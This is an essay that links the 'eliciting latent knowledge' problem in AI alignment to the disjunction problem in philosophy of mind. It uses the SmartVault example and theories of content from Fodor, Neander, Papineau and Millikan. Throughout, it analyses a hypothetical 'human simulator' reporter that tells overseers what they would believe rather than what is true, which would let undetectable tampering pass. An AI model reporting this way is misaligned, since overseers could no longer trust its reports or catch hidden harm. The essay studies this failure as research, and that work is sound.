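# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge as a problem of indeterminate content

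## A trained reporter and the question of what its answers mean

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that no human can check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They credit other researchers with earlier versions of the problem and present their own contribution mainly as a more precise account of it. They worry most about a system that learns to give the answers people would believe, which may be false. These answers match the true ones on every question that people can check, so a training process that rewards correct answers rewards the system for giving either kind.

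Philosophers of mind have long worked on a problem of similar form. They ask what makes a state of a brain or other system about one thing and not another that regularly accompanies it. How far the two problems overlap depends on the details of each, and those of ELK are easiest to see in the example that Christiano and colleagues use throughout their report.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are parts that can move or act on something. The owner can watch the room through the camera but cannot work out how to operate all the actuators against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a trained model called the predictor. It takes in the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system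 carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. The designers train another model to predict these judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos score well.

A person can judge the predicted video without understanding the actions that lead to it. This is useful because the best defence of the diamond may be too complicated for anyone to follow. But some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a good fake, or feed the camera a false image, and the predicted video would look just as reassuring. More cameras would help somewhat. Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and because the owner would then be adding sensors to guard the diamond against the security system itself.

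"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using the predictor's own information instead. Suppose the camera will show a diamond only because someone is going to tamper with it. A predictor that forecasts this image correctly, and not by luck, must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. In that loose sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The designers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which takes a question in ordinary language and the predictor's internal states, and outputs an answer. If the reporter honestly answered the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the owner could reject every plan that ends in a faked image, even without understanding how the fake works.

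Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so the obvious training strategy uses the easy ones. In these, a weak AI operates the vault, and people can tell everything that happened from the video and the actions. Some include tampering, but it is always crude and visible. People answer questions about each case, and training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers differ from theirs. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases where people could not have supplied the answer. This could work because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

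### Two reporters with the same loss

To find out whether the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it. Each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these fix a probability for every combination of values. Anyone who observes a few of the nodes can then calculate how likely the possible values of the others are, which is called inference.

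The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions to their known values, infers the rest, and outputs probabilities for the second part of the video. The human has a different net, with nodes for familiar matters such as where the diamond is. When people label the training data, they see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the values of their other nodes, and read the answer off whichever nodes bear on the question. A formula from the post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* states the procedure for an idealised human who makes observations ω and faces a question q:

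HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible history of the world and O(s) is what the human would observe if it were real. The human works out how probable each history is given the observations, and the function Answer turns those probabilities into words.

A reporter that does what its designers want is a **direct translator**. It computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. For example, the human node for the diamond's location might have the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and checks which of the human node's values covers that place. It then answers from the human nodes as a human would. If the diamond is in the pack, the answer is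 "no", even if the video looks fine.

The **human simulator** takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on these to compute HumanAnswer. The predictor's information about the robber's pack affects the answer only through its effect on the predicted video. The human simulator therefore fills in the human nodes with what a human would believe after seeing that video and those actions, rather than with what a human should believe, as the direct translator does.

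Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot specify in general what the translating functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translation would go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. They do make the functions completely explicit for one case, a world that follows the rules of the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes by fixed rules. The predictor knows the rules and assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. The humans in this world observe only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by familiar types of objects, each of which is in fact a particular pattern of cells. Suppose the question is how likely a certain object is to be at a certain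 place and time. The direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all histories that contain the object's pattern at that place and time. The human simulator calculates, for each history, the counts that humans would observe and how probable the object would seem to them, then averages these results, weighted by the predictor's probabilities for the histories.

So direct translation has a definite meaning in at least one world. That world is an easy case, though, because its inventors wrote down both the cells and the human concepts and could state which pattern goes with which object, whereas a real predictor comes with no such mapping.

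Let T be the condition that the diamond is in the room, and let B be the condition that a human who saw the video and the actions would believe it is there. The direct translator answers "yes" when T holds according to the predictor's information, and the human simulator answers "yes" when B holds.

| Case | T | B | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the camera works | holds | holds | "yes" | "yes" |
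| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | fails | fails | "no" | "no" |
| A robber takes the diamond behind a faked image that no human would detect | fails | holds | "no" | "yes" |

The training data contain cases like the visible theft and the undisturbed diamond, but none like the theft behind the faked image, because the human labels there would be wrong. On the cases in the data, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. (This assumes that the people who write the labels make no mistakes; if they do, the human simulator gets a lower loss by copying them.) The training data therefore don't favour either reporter. Gradient descent, the procedure that changes a network step by step to reduce its loss, might still produce the direct translator, if that happens to be the kind of function it tends to learn. But if it produces the human simulator, the owner still has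 a system that does best by tampering in ways people cannot notice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows the same contrast with two worlds that have identical predicted videos, where the human simulator answers "yes" in both and the direct translator answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

Christiano and colleagues call this a counterexample to the training strategy, meaning a possible case in which the strategy yields a reporter that gives an unambiguously wrong answer although the predictor knows better. They do not claim that the case is likely. They accept that real networks do not reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they want a strategy that works however the predictor works, and one that fails for a Bayes net does not meet that standard. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that ELK was unsolved in this worst-case sense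 and that the organisation had found a counterexample to every strategy it had considered.

The discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, raised a doubt about whether T and B are different conditions when the fake is perfect. Mark Xu wrote that it can be perfectly clear whether a state of the world contains a diamond even if no observations would let a human detect it. Ramana Kumar replied that these are the same kind of ambiguity, at least if the observations may include ones a human makes after, say, disabling the tiny robots that filter what reaches the human's eyes. Another reply, defending the report, pointed to toy universes in which an outsider can say exactly which features of the world normally give rise to beliefs about diamonds, and whether those features are present, although nobody inside could ever find out. The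 Game of Life world seems to be one of these. Kumar's point, even if correct, does not make T and B the same condition, because B concerns a human who saw this video and these actions, not one who has made every observation that anyone could make.

### Content and misrepresentation

Calling the human simulator's "yes" false in the case of the faked image assumes that the "yes" is about the diamond. If it stood for B, it would be correct, since a human who saw the video would believe that the diamond is there.

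Philosophers call what is at issue here **content**. The content of a state is what the state represents, and it determines the condition under which the state is correct. Suppose someone wakes up, sees bright light at the edge of the curtains, and concludes that today is sunny. In fact it is raining, and the light comes from a lamp on a building site. The belief is false because it is about the weather and the weather is not sunny. If its content had been only that there is a bright light outside, the same brain state would have been true. A state that occurs when the condition it represents does not hold is a **misrepresentation**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that many philosophers think nothing can represent without being able to misrepresent. The entry also distinguishes the question of why a state has any content at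 all from the question of why it has one content and not another. The choice between T and B belongs to the second question.

The owner of the diamond suffers the same loss either way, but the diagnosis differs. If the reporter's "yes" means T, it has made a mistake about the diamond, but if "yes" means B, it has accurately answered a different question from the one it was asked.

In English, "yes" in reply to "Is the diamond in the room?" means that the diamond is in the room, and the owner will read it that way. The word would mean this even if a coin toss had produced it, because its meaning comes from the people who speak the language. The word's meaning therefore does not settle the content of the state that leads the reporter to output it, or whether anything about the reporter, its training or its use gives that state a content of its own.

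**Teleosemantics** is a family of theories about where such content comes from. They hold that content depends at least partly on functions, and that a thing's function is usually what things of its kind were selected for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation similarly, as a departure from some mechanism's function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of cats. Cats that can represent birds eat better and leave more offspring, who are likely to share the ability, so explaining why cats represent birds can be like explaining why they have whiskers.

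Selection in this sense need not happen over evolutionary time. Several of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allow functions that come from learning, which makes them relevant to a trained network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a theory of this type, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, to suggest that AI systems could have representations without an evolutionary history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes, more specifically, that training is a form of artificial selection and that a configuration of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

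This proposal runs into trouble when applied to the SmartVault. Training kept the machinery behind the reporter's "yes" because its answers matched the labels. In the training data T held exactly when B did, so the answers matched the labels under either reading. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and even complete evidence might not resolve it. *ELK Thought Dump* brings in the "radical interpreter" of philosophy, a hypothetical being who has all the information needed to determine what a language means but does not yet understand the language. Unlike the vault's owner, this being could inspect all of the reporter's weights, its whole training history and the room itself. Would those facts be enough to fix the content of the answer? What, if anything, makes the reporter's "yes" mean T and not B?

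## The disjunction problem and the main answers to it

Philosophers who ask what fixes the content of a state usually want an answer that does not mention meaning, because meaning is what they are trying to explain. Causes are an obvious candidate. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents that a horse is present if and only if every occurrence of the state is caused by a horse. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gives the best-known statement of the problem with such theories, known as the disjunction problem.

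Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. A cow has now caused the state that should mean "horse". Every occurrence of the state is caused by either a horse or a cow on a dark night, so on the simple theory the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", a disjunction (a statement of the form "A or B"). That is true of the cow, so the person has made no mistake. Any other mistake would disappear in the same way, since whatever causes the state becomes part of what it means. For this reason, explaining how error is possible and explaining what fixes content are a single task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories.

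*Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, gives two reasons why the problem remains even if only reliable causes determine what a state means. First, cows do reliably cause the state on a dark night, if the circumstances are described in enough detail. Second, people can make systematic mistakes. If someone regularly takes shrews for mice, then shrews reliably cause the state that should mean "mouse".

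Another reply counts only the causes that operate in good conditions. Nobody confuses horses with cows at close range in daylight, so the content would not include cows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two objections to this, both originally Fodor's. The first is that the reply doesn't explain why the state means "horse" and not "horse in good light". The second is that it doesn't explain why the state keeps the same meaning in the dark, since it might mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night. Fodor's own solution ranks the causal connections by how they depend on one another. Many other philosophers have appealed to functions instead.

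### How functions restore error and leave content open

A mercury thermometer shows how function can help with the disjunction problem. The height of the column depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. It measures temperature because that is its function, so if a change in pressure moves the column, the reading is wrong.

Thermometers get their functions from people, though, and a theory that relied on people's intentions would explain content in terms of more content. Natural selection can give something a function without anyone intending it. Suppose some rabbits inherit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, and the trait spreads because dogs notice these rabbits less often. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs, and if a stuffed dog sets them off, they misrepresent it as a dog.

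Fred Dretske made the idea more exact. He held that a state R indicates a condition C when C holds and the probability of C given R is one, as long as certain background conditions are in place. A state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, so indication alone cannot account for error. But a thing can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart does. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

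This allows for error only if the function is definite, and Fodor argued in 1990 that it is not. His example is a frog that feeds itself by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. He assumes, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. On that assumption, if snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the rival explanation that the frog's eye locates black dots, and snapping at black dots gets the frog flies because flies look like black dots. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, but if the detector's content depends on which description we choose, then nothing about the frog has fixed that content.

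The choice matters when someone rolls a small dark pellet past the frog. The frog's state is wrong if it means "fly" or "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", in which case the frog has only been unlucky.

Fodor's argument relies on the claim that if two descriptions apply to exactly the same things, one can replace the other in the phrase "was selected for representing things as F" without making a true sentence false. *Darwin and Disjunction* rejects this claim. It argues that a state solves a problem posed by selection only under particular descriptions, and that biologists could not otherwise state the generalisations of branches of evolutionary theory such as foraging theory. In the frog's case, one might say that flies feed frogs and mere specks don't, so "speck" is the wrong description.

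This kind of reply tends to rule out more than its proponents want. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used it for cases like that of the rabbits, arguing that the neurons register dogs because dogs prey on rabbits and things that merely look like dogs do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, Nicholas Agar replied that the correct explanation of the rabbits' survival is that the neurons pick out a predator with certain characteristics, whether or not it is a dog.

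Measuring the benefits does not settle the matter, as Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows with a creature called Democritus. A mechanism in its brain switches on whenever something orange and round is near, and only then, and makes Democritus grab the thing and eat it. Most orange round things in its surroundings are peaches, which are good for it, but some are not. For any property F that the mechanism might have the function of indicating, its contribution to fitness is an average over four types of case:

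FC(F) = P(F) · [P(on | F) · w(on | F) + P(off | F) · w(off | F)] + P(not F) · [P(on | not F) · w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) · w(off | not F)]

P stands for probability and w for the effect on fitness. The mechanism scores a hit when it is on and F is present, a miss when it is off and F is present, a false alarm when it is on without F, and a correct rejection when it is off without F. Martínez finds that FC(peach) = FC(orange and round). Suppose ten orange round things come near Democritus. Nine are peaches, which add 5 units of fitness each, and eating the tenth takes away 1 unit. As a peach detector, the mechanism has nine hits that add 45 units and one false alarm that takes away 1. As a detector of orange round things, it has ten hits that add an average of 4.4 units each. The total is 44 both times because the two descriptions classify the same ten meals differently. The totals are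 equal even though one of the orange round things isn't a peach, whereas Fodor assumed that the rival properties always occur together.

### Four kinds of indeterminacy

Philosophers have put several different problems under the heading of indeterminacy, and a theory that solves one may not solve another. In the case of the frog, the rival contents look like this:

| What is open | Rival contents | Why selection does not decide |
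|---|---|---|
| Whether the content is a disjunction | "fly" or "fly or pellet" | Every fly that the frog's ancestors ate was also a fly or a pellet |
| Which of several accompanying properties it concerns | "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing" | The things that the ancestors caught had all these properties |
| How far along the causal path it lies | "fly" or "pattern of light on the retina" | The frog responds to the fly by responding to the light |
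| How specific it is | "food" or "food that carries no infection, with no crow nearby" | Only catches that met the further conditions did the ancestors any good |

Pellets played no part in the evolution of frogs. But every fly is also "a fly or a pellet" and "a fly or a flying pig", so the history of selection fits these disjunctions as well as it fits "fly". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga considers it unfair to hold this against theories of content in particular, because distinguishing natural properties from contrived ones is a general problem in philosophy that nobody has to solve before saying what frogs represent. This reply seems right for flying pigs, but it helps less when neither condition is contrived and both were common while the function was being acquired.

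Accompanying properties are a problem even without Fodor's assumption that they always occur together, because selection favours most traits for a whole chain of effects. In Neander's example, an altered form of haemoglobin that increased oxygen uptake spread through a population of antelopes. The extra oxygen let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. All of these effects were adaptive and contributed to the selection of the trait, so all of them seem to belong to its function. The frog's detector likewise responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, get nutrients from them and so survive. Both the look of the prey and its food value help to explain why the detector was selected, and they would do so even if many dark specks were inedible.

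Dretske's best-known example concerns near and distant causes. Certain ocean bacteria need surroundings without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, whose attraction to magnetic north directs the bacteria down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen. A person who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, this is a case of misrepresentation. But one can also say that their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, which they have done perfectly, because the bar magnet changed that direction. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, since the bacteria had no other way of finding the sediment.

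Giving the bacteria a second way of finding oxygen-free water would not settle what they represent. If they could also use light sensors, the magnetosomes and sensors together might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", which is a disjunction of near causes. Dretske eventually proposed that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, and philosophers still dispute whether this works. Few people would mind if bacteria turned out to represent nothing in particular, but the problem also arises for human vision. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not the light it reflects, and so may walk over and sit on it.

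Artiga calls this the horizontal problem, because the candidates lie at different points along the path to the representation. He contrasts it with a vertical problem, in which the candidates are different properties of one state of affairs, such as being a mosquito, being nutritious and being small. The vertical problem includes the question of how specific the content is. An infected fly would harm the frog, and a nearby crow might too, so one could argue that the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow around. For Democritus, Martínez extends the series to peaches that are not poisoned and not near predators, and finally to whatever is good for Democritus. Contents about shadows on the retina or the activity of groups of neurons are at the opposite extreme.

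A theory could easily avoid indeterminacy by choosing one of these contents or including them all. Agar, for example, suggests that the frog represents small, dark, moving frog food. Artiga objects that a theory must also give plausible results. He borrows an extreme example from Neander, in which a theory says that every mental state represents that today is Tuesday. That theory would leave nothing indeterminate, but it would be terrible. Any answer therefore has to give a principled reason for its choice, and the content it chooses has to be at least roughly what common sense and science would expect.

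### Neander's answer from the causes of a representation

On Neander's account, a representation's content is whatever past selection favoured the mechanism that produces it for responding to. A mechanism responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes it to do something. If red things cause a visual system to enter a certain state, and selection favoured the system partly for this disposition, then the system has the function of entering that state in response to red, and the state represents red.

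A frog's visual system is not sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious or belongs to Diptera, the biological order of flies. Selection cannot have favoured ancestral frogs for a sensitivity that none of them had. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, because such things were often nutritious. On Neander's theory, the frog's state therefore means roughly "there is something small, dark and moving". This holds even if all such things in the frog's habitat are flies, because the theory assigns content according to what the mechanism is causally sensitive to. The theory also excludes freedom from infection from the content, because the frog's visual system cannot detect that either.

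So far the theory does not rule out that the frog's state represents the light on its retina, since the frog responds to that too. Neander adds a condition for such cases. Suppose selection favoured a system for producing R in response to both a distant condition C and a nearer one. R represents C rather than the nearer condition if selection favoured the response to the nearer condition because it was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. The frog's state therefore represents things in front of it rather than the light, because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to those things.

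On Neander's theory, the frog is wrong in fewer cases than one might expect. It makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a pellet, because the pellet is small, dark and moving. But a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its visual state is then false on this theory too.

The most serious objection to such a theory is that many representations are about things that cannot cause them. Millikan points out that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Her other example is a tortoise that recognises food. Being nutritious is an invisible property and cannot cause a visual state, so it is unclear how, on such a theory, the tortoise could represent something as food.

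Neander can reply that her theory covers only the representations that the senses produce, and that these should have modest contents. According to mainstream theories of vision, the visual system represents the surface features of objects before anything represents the deeper properties that matter for survival, so a theory on which the frog sees only "food" would fit them badly. This is a good reply for the frog, but it leaves open how one gets from such contents to those of human beliefs. Martínez complains that Neander expected her theory to serve as a foundation for more sophisticated contents but did not indicate how. The reply also doesn't answer Todd Ganson's objection, which is about the senses themselves. Some visual cues are statistically but not causally related to an object's distance. People still seem to represent distance on the basis of these cues, and Ganson argues that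 Neander cannot accommodate this.

### Papineau's answer from desires

David Papineau begins with desires and the actions they lead to. On his theory, the content of a desire is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. This is the effect for which the desire was favoured, either by natural selection among our ancestors or by reward during a person's own learning. Beliefs get their contents from desires. A belief's truth condition is, roughly, the condition that guarantees actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with.

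Suppose a desire for food, together with some belief, makes a person look in the fridge. The action will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the belief means. It cannot mean merely that something in the fridge looks like food, because a plastic apple would make that true without satisfying the desire. On this theory, a belief can therefore be about one property rather than another even if the person has always met the two together and cannot tell them apart by sight.

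This works only if the desire is definitely for food. But the desire leads to bodily movements, then eating, then the uptake of nutrients, and finally greater biological fitness. Producing any of these effects could count as the desire's purpose. If the desire is really for nutrients, the belief is about nutrients too, and the indeterminacy has only moved from beliefs to desires. This seems the most damaging objection to Papineau's theory, since everything else in it depends on the contents of desires.

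Papineau replies that a desire's content comes from its specific function. One can explain an organism by dividing it into parts, saying what each part contributes, and then dividing those parts further. A desire's specific function is its immediate effect at the lowest level where the desire is still a single, undivided part. This excludes the uptake of nutrients and the increase in fitness, which come after the immediate effect. Whether the reply fully resolves the indeterminacy is controversial. For instance, bodily movements come before getting food, and one would need to show that they don't count as the immediate effect.

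Papineau's theory also has difficulty with desires that neither evolution nor learning ever favoured, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. He could say that such desires combine concepts that got their contents in simpler desires and beliefs, but the details still need working out. People also act on many beliefs at once, so he compares different sets of beliefs that share a member to find what that member contributes. True beliefs are supposed to guarantee success, but an action can fail even when all of a person's beliefs are true, because of something they have no beliefs about, such as gravity or the amount of oxygen in the air. Philosophers have proposed different repairs, and it remains unclear which is right.

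Papineau at first doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires have determinate contents, which would leave the frog's case unresolved. In 2016 he extended his theory to such creatures. In the extended theory, a representation belongs to a system in which one part produces it and another acts on it. Its content is the condition that ensures the resulting behaviour fulfils the system's specific function. The account of beliefs and desires becomes a special case.

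### Where the debate stands

Philosophers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Altschul (2015) still treats the disjunction problem as a serious shortcoming of both causal and teleological theories of perceptual content. Martínez suspects that people stopped writing about indeterminacy because they had reached a stalemate, not because anyone had solved it, and Artiga reports a consensus that no proposal is convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories (2022 revision) is more favourable. According to the entry, accompanying properties and long chains of effects may be fatal to simple teleological theories, but current theories have ample resources to deal with both. Philosophers still debate whether these solutions succeed or lead to worse problems.

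These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Each leading theory gives the frog's state a fairly definite content, but the content differs between theories. On Neander's theory it is "small, dark, moving thing", and on Millikan's, which gives more weight to the mechanism that uses the representation, it is "frog food". Martínez takes the properties in the competing candidates, looks for the natural kind that explains why they so often occur together, and arrives at something like "fly". Artiga reaches the same content by combining this idea with Millikan's theory and an account of explanation. Nicholas Shea's newer theory resembles Millikan's and Papineau's closely enough that it may share their difficulty with overly specific contents. Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single content.

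Intuition is too coarse to choose among these. As Martínez says of Democritus, we can rule out "there is a fitness-enhancing orange thing here", but we have no settled view on whether the creature represents a peach or food. The disagreement is therefore partly about what we need contents for, and Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show how much the content we assign can depend on this. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation made red things produce an enjoyable brain state in some of them. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise, and so they happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favoured the mutation only because it kept them away from the snorf. The state represents red on Neander's theory and a place free of snorf on Millikan's.

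Pietroski thinks behaviour supports "red", because the kimu would eagerly join the snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer. She argues that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. One can reply that wanting to see red is reason enough. One can also doubt that the role of contents in the sciences of the mind and brain is to make behaviour look reasonable, even if that is their role in everyday talk.

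## Whether the human simulator is an instance of the disjunction problem

The SmartVault looks like another example for these theories to explain. Writing out the argument for this view helps to test it. In the argument, "yes" stands for the internal state that leads the reporter to output the word, not for the word itself.

1. Training rewards "yes" on a case exactly when the label for that case is "yes".
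2. On every training case T and B agree, and the label agrees with both.
3. The content of a state is the condition that training selected the state to track.
4. So training does not settle whether "yes" means T or B.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, because someone could accept all three premises and still hold that training selected "yes" for tracking T alone. The missing assumption is Fodor's claim about the frog, that selection cannot favour one of two descriptions over the other if both apply to exactly the same things. Philosophers who reject that claim can reject the argument too, but they would have to say which description explains the reporter's success. The reporter succeeded by matching labels, and it is not obvious whether tracking T or tracking B explains that.

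### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of the simplest training strategy, in which the loss depends only on the answers. Other strategies add a penalty for some feature of the computation, such as the time it takes. Two reporters that give the same answers can then have different losses, so training rewards more than a match with the label. The argument extends to such a strategy only if the penalty doesn't separate T from B either.

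Premise 2 is true because the designers chose the cases that way. But T and B relate to the label differently even when they agree. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an earlier version of the difficulty. One person puts objects in front of an AI system's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on a pedestal. The system is supposed to learn from the button presses what a strawberry on the pedestal is. Other concepts may sort the examples just as well, including "thing from a strawberry farm", "thing that makes the second person think of a strawberry" and "event that leads to a press of the button". The strawberry affects the button only through what the second person sees and thinks, so Yudkowsky compares the labels to a finger pointing at the strawberry, which the system may mistake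 for the strawberry itself.

The vault's labels arise in much the same way. The diamond affects the video, the video affects what the labeller believes, and the belief produces the label. If someone had replaced the diamond with a perfect fake in one of the training cases, T would have failed, B would still have held, and the label would have been "yes". If someone had instead left the diamond in place and fed the camera a picture of an empty pedestal, the label would have been "no". In both cases the label would have matched B. Christiano and colleagues accept that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

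The argument that training settled the matter in favour of B also supports another reading. If the content of "yes" is whatever explains why "yes" earned its reward, the labeller's belief is a better candidate than the diamond. But the press of the button is a better candidate still, since that is what the training process records, and "yes" would then mean only that the label will be "yes". By the same reasoning, a child who learns the word "dog" from a parent's corrections would have a concept of whatever the parent approves of calling a dog, which few people would accept. However, a child also plays with dogs and sometimes gets bitten, whereas only the labels count for or against the reporter's answers. The comparison with children therefore weakens the case for B without refuting it.

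Premise 3 is the most doubtful of the three, partly because it is unclear whether training selects anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which treats training as artificial selection, points out that mutations in nature are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss. This difference seems harmless, because hearts would have the function of pumping blood however the mutations behind them arose. Training also makes no copies, but that may not matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories mentions a proposal by Justin Garson on which a process can count as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces.

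A more important difference is that natural selection works on variants that exist side by side, such as rabbits with and without the neurons that register dogs. Gradient descent changes a single set of weights in small steps, and a run that ends with a human simulator may never have come near a direct translator. In such a run the two never competed, so it is unclear what it would mean for training to have selected the reporter for tracking B and not T.

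Premise 3 is also cruder than the leading theories of content. Neander's theory, for instance, distinguishes the two reporters because it implies that selection cannot have favoured a system for a sensitivity it never had. If the predicted video and the actions stay the same, only the direct translator's answer still depends on where the predictor represents the diamond as being. If the human simulator was never sensitive to the diamond except through the video, training cannot have selected it for any other sensitivity to it. Its "yes" would then mean something like B, or perhaps that the video has a certain look, while the direct translator's "yes" would mean T.

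Neander's theory would need changes before it could apply here. It covers only the senses. It also requires that the diamond's fate, or someone's belief about it, be able to cause the reporter's answer, and neither can when the owner is checking a plan, because both are still in the future. But the theory does show that "training" is ambiguous in the conclusion. If it means the cases and their labels, then training does not settle whether "yes" means T or B. But if it means the reporter's whole history, including what its mechanism was able to respond to at each stage, the premises don't show that training leaves the meaning unsettled.

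### A thousand cases and four candidate contents

Suppose the owner trains a reporter on 1,000 labelled cases. In 600 of them the diamond is in place and looks safe, and in the other 400 a robber takes it in plain view. T and B are the obvious candidates for the content of "yes", but they can be combined into two more. "T or B" holds if at least one of them does, and "T and B" holds only if both do. All four candidates hold in the 600 cases and fail in the 400. A reporter that answers "yes" when a given candidate holds and "no" when it fails will therefore match every label, whichever of the four it tracks.

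The candidates differ only in cases missing from the data. The diamond may be gone but look safe, because a robber has hidden the theft with a faked image. Or it may be present but look gone, because someone has fed the camera a picture of an empty pedestal.

| Condition that "yes" tracks | Labels matched in training | Answer when the diamond is gone but looks safe | Answer when the diamond is present but looks gone |
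|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000 of 1,000 | "no" | "yes" |
| B | 1,000 of 1,000 | "yes" | "no" |
| T or B | 1,000 of 1,000 | "yes" | "yes" |
| T and B | 1,000 of 1,000 | "no" | "no" |

Only the reporter that tracks T is right about the diamond in both of the missing cases. Another million cases like the first thousand would not help single it out, because they would contain the same two combinations of T and B. The data fix the answer for two of the four possible combinations, and the answer for each of the other two can go either way, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 rules. The table therefore contains every rule that depends only on T and B and fits the data. The number of rules that fit rises quickly with more conditions. If a third condition, such as the press of a button, had also agreed with T and B throughout training, six of the eight combinations would be missing from the data, and 2⁶ = 64 rules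 would fit.

Correct labels for the missing cases would shorten the list. One hidden theft labeled "no" rules out B and "T or B", and one hidden diamond labeled "yes" rules out B and "T and B". The owner needs both to be left with T alone, but may not need to rule out "T and B". A reporter that tracks "T and B" raises a false alarm when the camera wrongly shows an empty pedestal, but it never approves a plan that loses the diamond. A reporter that tracks "T or B" is as dangerous as the human simulator, since it also answers "yes" when a fake hides the theft. Such a reporter is not far-fetched, because Christiano and colleagues describe one that stops as soon as it finds an argument for either T or B.

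The human simulator tracks B, which is false when the diamond is present but looks gone, so strictly speaking it does not track a disjunction of T with something else. In the frog's case, the counterpart of B is "small, dark, moving thing", a property that accompanied the intended one, rather than "fly or pellet".

### Which mechanism results and what it means

The rows of the table can describe four reporters that behave differently, or four interpretations of a single reporter. Fodor's problem is about interpretations. Everyone agrees that the frog will snap at a pellet, and the open question is whether its state is in error when it does.

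The same question applies to a human simulator, which answers "yes" when the diamond is gone but looks safe, and "no" when the diamond is present but looks gone. Both answers are wrong if "yes" means T, and both are right if it means B. If it means "T or B", only the "no" is wrong, and if it means "T and B", only the "yes" is wrong. This is a standard question about content, and the human simulator is as good an example of it as the frog.

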